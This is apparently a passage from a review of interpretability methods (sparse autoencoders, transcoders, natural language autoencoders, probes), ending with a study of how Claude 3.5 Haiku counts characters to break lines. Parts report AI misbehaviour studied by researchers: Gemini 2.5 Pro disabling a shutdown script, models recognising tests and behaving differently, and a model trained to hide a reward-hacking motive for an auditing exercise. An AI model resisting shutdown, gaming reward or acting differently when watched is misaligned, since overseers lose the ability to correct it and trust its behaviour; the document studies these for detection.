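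Steering with latents often fails partly because the usual ways of labelling a latent reveal little about its effects. In May 2026, Anthropic described two cross-layer transcoder latents that looked almost identical. Both were active on the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

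The two latents fed into different later latents. The first fed into latents for naming colours, and the second into latents for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. The researchers therefore predicted that the second latent would matter if they asked for the hex value of green, and it did. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

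To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right latent first, and guessing would give 0.5.

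| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual information, the ranking was barely better than guessing. The later connections helped, but the best score was still far from 0, and ten groups is a small sample. The connections also depend on how faithful the transcoder is. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

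SAE latents did no better than a much simpler method at suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 per cent.

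The vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of the test, in which case the steering itself would have caused some of the 8 per cent. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but important to check. A similar intervention by Nguyen and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B had almost no effect on behaviour, so the method does not always work.

### Finding what no one thought to look for

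In all the comparisons so far, the researcher already knew which concept to look for. Google DeepMind argues that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows the concept in advance. Its researchers recommend building a dataset when there is a clear thing to study, but they still call SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery".

One of their examples began as a study of why models generate made-up facts. The researchers came across SAE latents that seemed active only on names the model had information about, and others that seemed active only on names it had none about. They tested these latents by steering, and found that changing them could make a model generate made-up facts about an unknown name or answer "I don't know" to an easy question. Someone could have trained a probe for this distinction, but they would have had to think of the distinction first.

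SAE latents can also reveal problems in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activation didn't match the label did look wrong. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgement differed from the label in 25 per cent of cases. In another dataset, meant for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that mostly responded to punctuation did well because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

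Simpler methods found both problems too, so these cases are weaker evidence for SAEs than they first appeared. A logistic regression probe flagged many of the same ungrammatical sentences. When the researchers ran the probe for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE still has some practical advantages, because its latents may already have labels and can show several influences separately, while a probe combines them into one score.

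A more demanding test is to train a model to hide something and ask an auditor to find it. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide why. The auditor has to discover that the model does this to exploit errors in how its answers are scored.

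In the original exercise, researchers who did not know the goal found it, some with the help of SAEs. However, they could also search the training data, and Google DeepMind notes that some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate search for the suspicious documents. A later experiment supports this criticism. AI agents acting as auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include.

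### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method skips the list of latents and describes the activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model they want to study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training minimises the average of

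|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the second model's reconstruction. The second model learns by ordinary regression. The first learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that allow a better reconstruction more likely.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text that the second model could still decode. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that came before each activation, then penalise large departures from that starting point. The finished systems leave 20 to 40 per cent of the activations' variance unexplained. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French makes the reconstruction only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a hidden code.

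The method helped to explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious hint in the prompt, which suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it would have been hard to think of the right question to test with a supervised method.

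They also repeated the audit of the model with the hidden motive, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The SAE and the natural language autoencoder were both trained on general text that did not include the invented documents. The auditor could find the root cause with the natural language autoencoder, even without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

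The natural language autoencoder had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had read the invented documents. It was also sensitive to the choice of layer, and one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. When the auditor could search only the early training data, where the documents were, searching worked well and adding the descriptions did not help. The auditor had no transcoders, so the experiment does not show whether tracing the model's computation would have worked better than either tool.

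Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but did not say so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any of the 50 referred to a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as it should if the method works. The researchers did not compare the method with a probe or with asking the model afterwards, and they say either might also work.

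The descriptions often contain false statements, which is the main weakness. A description of a text about Korean history might name a king whom the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text, but they can't check claims about what the model believes in the same way, and such a claim could be the first model's guess based on the rest of the activation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description. A probe or an SAE latent may be badly labelled, but researchers can see exactly how it computed its score.

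Producing the descriptions also takes a lot of computation. The reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Der and colleagues trained their turn-averaged SAE in 6 processor-hours, although the set-ups were different. Describing one activation requires generating about 500 tokens, so running the method on every token of a long conversation is impractical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the method to suggest explanations and then test them by other means. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculator and gave its own answer. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

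### What the laboratories chose to work on

After these negative results, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that they would give less priority to basic research on SAEs. They made this decision because several groups had looked for tasks on which SAEs beat strong baselines and had found few. They did not consider their own probing result decisive. They expected transcoders to have the same limits, though they reported no transcoder results on harmful intent.

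By December 2025, the team had gone further and given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal, as Nanda (2025) explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It would instead work on specific safety problems, using whichever method was simplest, and measure progress on tasks with a clear outcome, such as finding a hidden goal. The written version explains that the team had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations for a given number of active latents, without learning what better reconstruction would make possible.

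In one investigation using the new approach, Google DeepMind's researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

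Google DeepMind continued to work on the older tools, releasing Gemma Scope 2 later the same month. It still recommends SAEs for exploring a model's behaviour and considers attribution graphs a standard method for anyone who already has the transcoders.

Anthropic took a somewhat different course. It kept publishing work on the tools themselves, including research on which latents steer and, in June 2026, turn-averaged SAEs. It also used the tools to audit models before release, and it plans to add checks based on natural language autoencoders. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a practical reason for the new method: the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Google DeepMind describes Anthropic's approach as more open-ended exploration, often with a measurable task only at the end.

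Some researchers think the shift toward practical tasks has gone too far. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more narrowly that if a method that examines a model's internals has to beat methods that don't, researchers will keep whatever wins, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

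The second objection is partly right. The living-room latent did worse than logistic regression on the French texts, but studying it showed exactly what it responded to, which a comparison of scores doesn't measure. However, if nobody tests an explanation against a practical outcome, it can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing, as the early reports of better SAE probes were.

Researchers at Google DeepMind accept that undirected research may produce the largest advances and that part of the field should continue it, but they disagree about how large that part should be. They argue that too many people already choose such work because they enjoy it, and suggest stopping after about two weeks to check whether an idea is making progress. Two weeks may be too short for some problems. Smith and colleagues themselves consider Matryoshka SAEs a promising advance, and those came from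 studying why ordinary SAEs fail.

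## One question taken through all three methods: when to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Nobody needs a language model for this, but it is a good case for comparing the three methods because anyone can calculate the right answer at every position.

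Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width. A person can see a line filling up, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't include the length of any word. In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so Haiku starts a new line. In a version about tin, the line would reach only 46, and Haiku writes "tin" on the same line.

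The hypothesis is that Haiku counts the characters in the current line, compares the count with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word fits in the space left. To test this, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

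### The count is easy to read

A linear regression probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, so it explained 98.5 per cent of the variance. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would still leave a typical error of about five characters. A classifier with a separate probe direction for each of the 150 counts also had a typical error of five characters. The count can therefore be read from the model very early, but only approximately.

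The high R² doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction. The count could follow a curve like a spiral staircase, where height tells you how many steps someone has climbed even though they have also been going in circles. A regression probe can find the direction that corresponds to height and miss the circular movement in other dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to explain the whole behaviour with probes and activation patching, partly to see whether they needed a dictionary, but they made little progress. Some of their probes were for quantities that mixed the current count with the line width, which the model represents separately. They also didn't know where to look for the width, because they hadn't expected the model to represent it only on the newline tokens. They had started with regression probes, which look for a single direction.

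### Ten latents for position

They had more success with a weakly causal crosscoder that had a dictionary of 10 million latents. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, as an SAE latent does, but helps to reconstruct the stream at that layer and all later ones. A cross-layer transcoder also covers later layers, but it predicts MLP outputs rather than the residual stream.

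In an attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, two of the latents active on the word "called" seemed to depend on its position in the line, one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other roughly 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, since the second latent was active on "called" even though the count there was only 42. To find others, the researchers calculated each latent's average activation at every character count in the rewrapped text. Ten latents had activations that rose smoothly to a peak and fell again, each peaking at a different position. Neighbouring latents overlap, so for most counts two are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between the two peaks. Each latent also covers a wider range of counts towards the end of the line.

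This would have been hard to discover by reading the texts that activate each latent. Gurnee and colleagues had found dozens of latents that were vaguely about newlines, but couldn't tell them apart until they tested them on the rewrapped text. T-Tech's replication, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found the same hill-shaped profiles in SAE latents. It also found that automatic labels often miss these latents' role in counting.

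Crosscoders of other sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, so the ten latents were not an artifact of the dictionary's size. There was some splitting, with three latents all covering about 20 to 45 characters. One was active at every line width, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active close to the end of the line.

### Why the count lies on a curve

The overlapping hills suggested that the latents were approximating something continuous. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count and applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. Six dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance. In those dimensions, the averages form a long, twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. Researchers call such a curve a manifold. Unlike the circle of weekdays, it has two ends and changes gradually from one count to the next.

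One reason for the curve is that, by bending back and forth, it can keep neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish in only six dimensions. If the model placed the counts along a straight line with enough space between neighbours, count 150 would need a far larger activation than count 1. Most models rescale the residual stream before each layer, which would squeeze the large values together again. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but use 150 dimensions.

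A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two tokens by a dot product. If the count i and the width k were plain numbers, the dot product would be i × k. That product is 2,100 for a line with 42 of its 50 characters filled and 6,000 for a line with 60 of its 100 filled, although the second line has far more space left.

Suppose instead that the model places count i on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and width k at 2k degrees. The dot product is then

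cos(2(k − i)°)

which depends only on the number of characters left. If the head first rotates the counts by 16 degrees, the result is highest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the line width. A rotation is a linear operation, so an attention head can do it with its weights.

With one circle, the dot product falls slowly from its peak and is still cos 40° ≈ 0.77 with 28 characters left. Averaging the dot products from three circles, with 2, 4 and 6 degrees per character, lowers this to 0.15 while keeping the peak at 1. The three circles take up six dimensions. They simplify Haiku's curve, but the simplification is reasonable, because when Gurnee and colleagues described the curve with circles of this kind, they lost at most 10 per cent of the variance that the best directions could explain.

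As a side effect of the sharper peak, the similarity in the three-circle example falls to about −0.44 at 37 characters from the peak, then climbs back to 0 at 60. The researchers saw similar rebounds, which they call ringing, in the average activations, the probes and the latents.

The regression probe and the dictionary each capture part of this curve. The probe gives a position along one axis but leaves out the bends, which the model needs to compare counts. The ten latents mark points along the curve, and reconstructions from them follow it closely, with slight kinks near those points. But the dictionary doesn't group or order these latents, so the researchers had to do that themselves. The 150 probe directions trace the curve in more detail, but only someone who already suspected that the model represents a character count could have trained them.

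### Comparing the count with the width

Newline tokens have their own latents for the width of the line that has just ended. The attribution graph had connections from the previous newline to latents that predict a new line, but an ordinary graph doesn't show why the model attended to that newline. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues used a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). An attention score is a dot product between two vectors, one computed from the current token and one from an earlier token. If each token's activation is a sum of latents, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of latents, and a researcher can see which pairs contribute most.

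In this case, the strongest latent on the current token was for a count of about 35 to 50, and the strongest on the newline was for a previous line of about 40 to 60 characters. To look for a general rule, the researchers then passed the probe directions for every count and every width through the weight matrices that the head uses to compute its scores. Before this step, a count's direction was most similar to the direction for the equal width, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count aligned almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

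The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues call it a boundary head. Its output alone is ambiguous, because it is much the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other boundary heads in the same layer rotate the curve by different amounts, and the heads' combined output distinguishes the whole range of characters remaining.

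The model also has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Near the end of the model, these two lengths vary along almost perpendicular directions. A nine-character word needs a new line if only eight spaces are left, while an eight-character word fits in nine spaces. If both lengths lay along the same direction and added up, these two cases would be indistinguishable. With perpendicular directions, a flat boundary can separate them. A boundary based on average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91, and some of the errors occurred because Haiku predicted the wrong next word. The account is less complete for words made of several tokens, and it doesn't explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines.

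Attention heads also do most of the counting. Their outputs affected the count about four times as much as those of the MLP layers, and five heads in the first layer were enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Each of these heads attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts its attention to recent tokens. The size of this shift indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head converts the number of tokens into characters, at about four per token, and adjusts the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short.

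Transcoders replace only MLP layers, so a graph built from them would have left out most of the counting and the comparison. But Kamath and colleagues point out that the crosscoder, like SAEs, doesn't give connections through MLP layers a fixed strength.

### Changing the count

The researchers tested the account by removing the main directions of the count curve from an early layer. Predictions got much worse when the next token was a newline, but hardly changed for other tokens. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random directions.

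In a more precise test, they changed the model's representation of the character count on the aluminum prompt. At three neighbouring early layers, for the last two words, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for each of many other counts in turn. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku started a new line. They could also control the decision later in the model by editing the representation of the number of characters left, within a two-dimensional space.

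These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the count, though the precise one covers only one prompt. The researchers also noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attend to the symbols "@@" in records of changes to computer code. So they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt while keeping the line the same length. The heads attended to the symbols as well as to the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly.

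They compared this with 180 two-character insertions. Before any insertion, Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most insertions lowered this moderately and left the newline as the top prediction, but a few lowered it substantially, and most of those were related to code. The insertions that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to have larger effects. This fits the proposed mechanism, but code symbols might also lead Haiku to predict code, where line breaks follow other rules. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving "@@" in the text would help separate the two explanations.

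### The same question in Llama and Gemma

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. A regression probe did best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and three dimensions contained 96.8 per cent of the variance in the average activations. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the model's line-breaking errors, while removing three random ones had little effect.

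They then trained the model to make its activations at layer 5 follow a perfect helix, without training it on where the line breaks should go. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct breaks. But when they copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must have changed something else that affects the error, so the full improvement can't be credited to the helix, and the ablation is more direct evidence for it.

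In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder to re-examine the position latents in Gemma 3 4B, on passages from *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths of 30 to 80 characters. Of the eight latents with the cleanest peaks at layer 20, seven each tracked the activity of a single neuron across the line, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.98. One of the seven resembled its neuron in this profile but not in its weights, so it wasn't a copy in the stricter sense.

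A matching profile is weak evidence by itself that a latent copies a neuron. The eighth latent's broad profile correlated above 0.7 with 462 neurons, but none of them had similar weights. The result also depends on selecting latents with clean peaks. Across all 34 layers, 142 latents passed a looser test for a peak, and 27 of them were copies of neurons.

Even so, if individual neurons in Gemma respond to particular stretches of the line, the division into overlapping ranges is partly the model's own and not just a product of the transcoder. A researcher could also have found most of these eight position detectors without training a transcoder.

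The result is harder to apply to Haiku. Gemma's smooth curve appears only at layers 18 to 22, whereas Haiku's, which is built mostly by attention, is present by layer 2. Gemma's count affects its line breaks more strongly in the first few layers, before the clear curve appears, and ablating the later neurons reduces the model's accuracy only slightly. Those neurons may therefore respond to a count that the model has already used. Nobody has published the same comparison with neurons for Haiku.

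### One method at a time

If Gurnee and colleagues had used only the regression probe, they could easily have concluded that Haiku stores the character count along one direction, like the height on the staircase. If they had also probed for the line width on ordinary words, they would probably have concluded that the model doesn't represent it. Both conclusions would have been wrong, though the R² of 0.985 would have seemed to be strong evidence for the first.

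With only the dictionary, the researchers would have had a set of position detectors, if they had recognised them among the dozens of newline latents. They would naturally have concluded, correctly, that Haiku sorts positions into about ten overlapping ranges, but this doesn't explain how the model compares a position with the line width.

An attribution graph alone would have given the researchers the right order of steps for the aluminum prompt, in which the count and the width determine the space left and the model then compares that space with the next word. But they would have had to accept the attention to the previous newline without explaining it. Even with the attention analysis, they might have described the comparison as a long list of rules, such as "a count of 35 to 50 after a line of 40 to 60". They needed the curve to see that one rotation does the same job for every width.

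The curve also took the most work to find. Gurnee and colleagues could plot it because by then they knew the quantity was a character count and could calculate its true value for every token. They expect such curves to be much harder to find for concepts that nobody knows how to measure.
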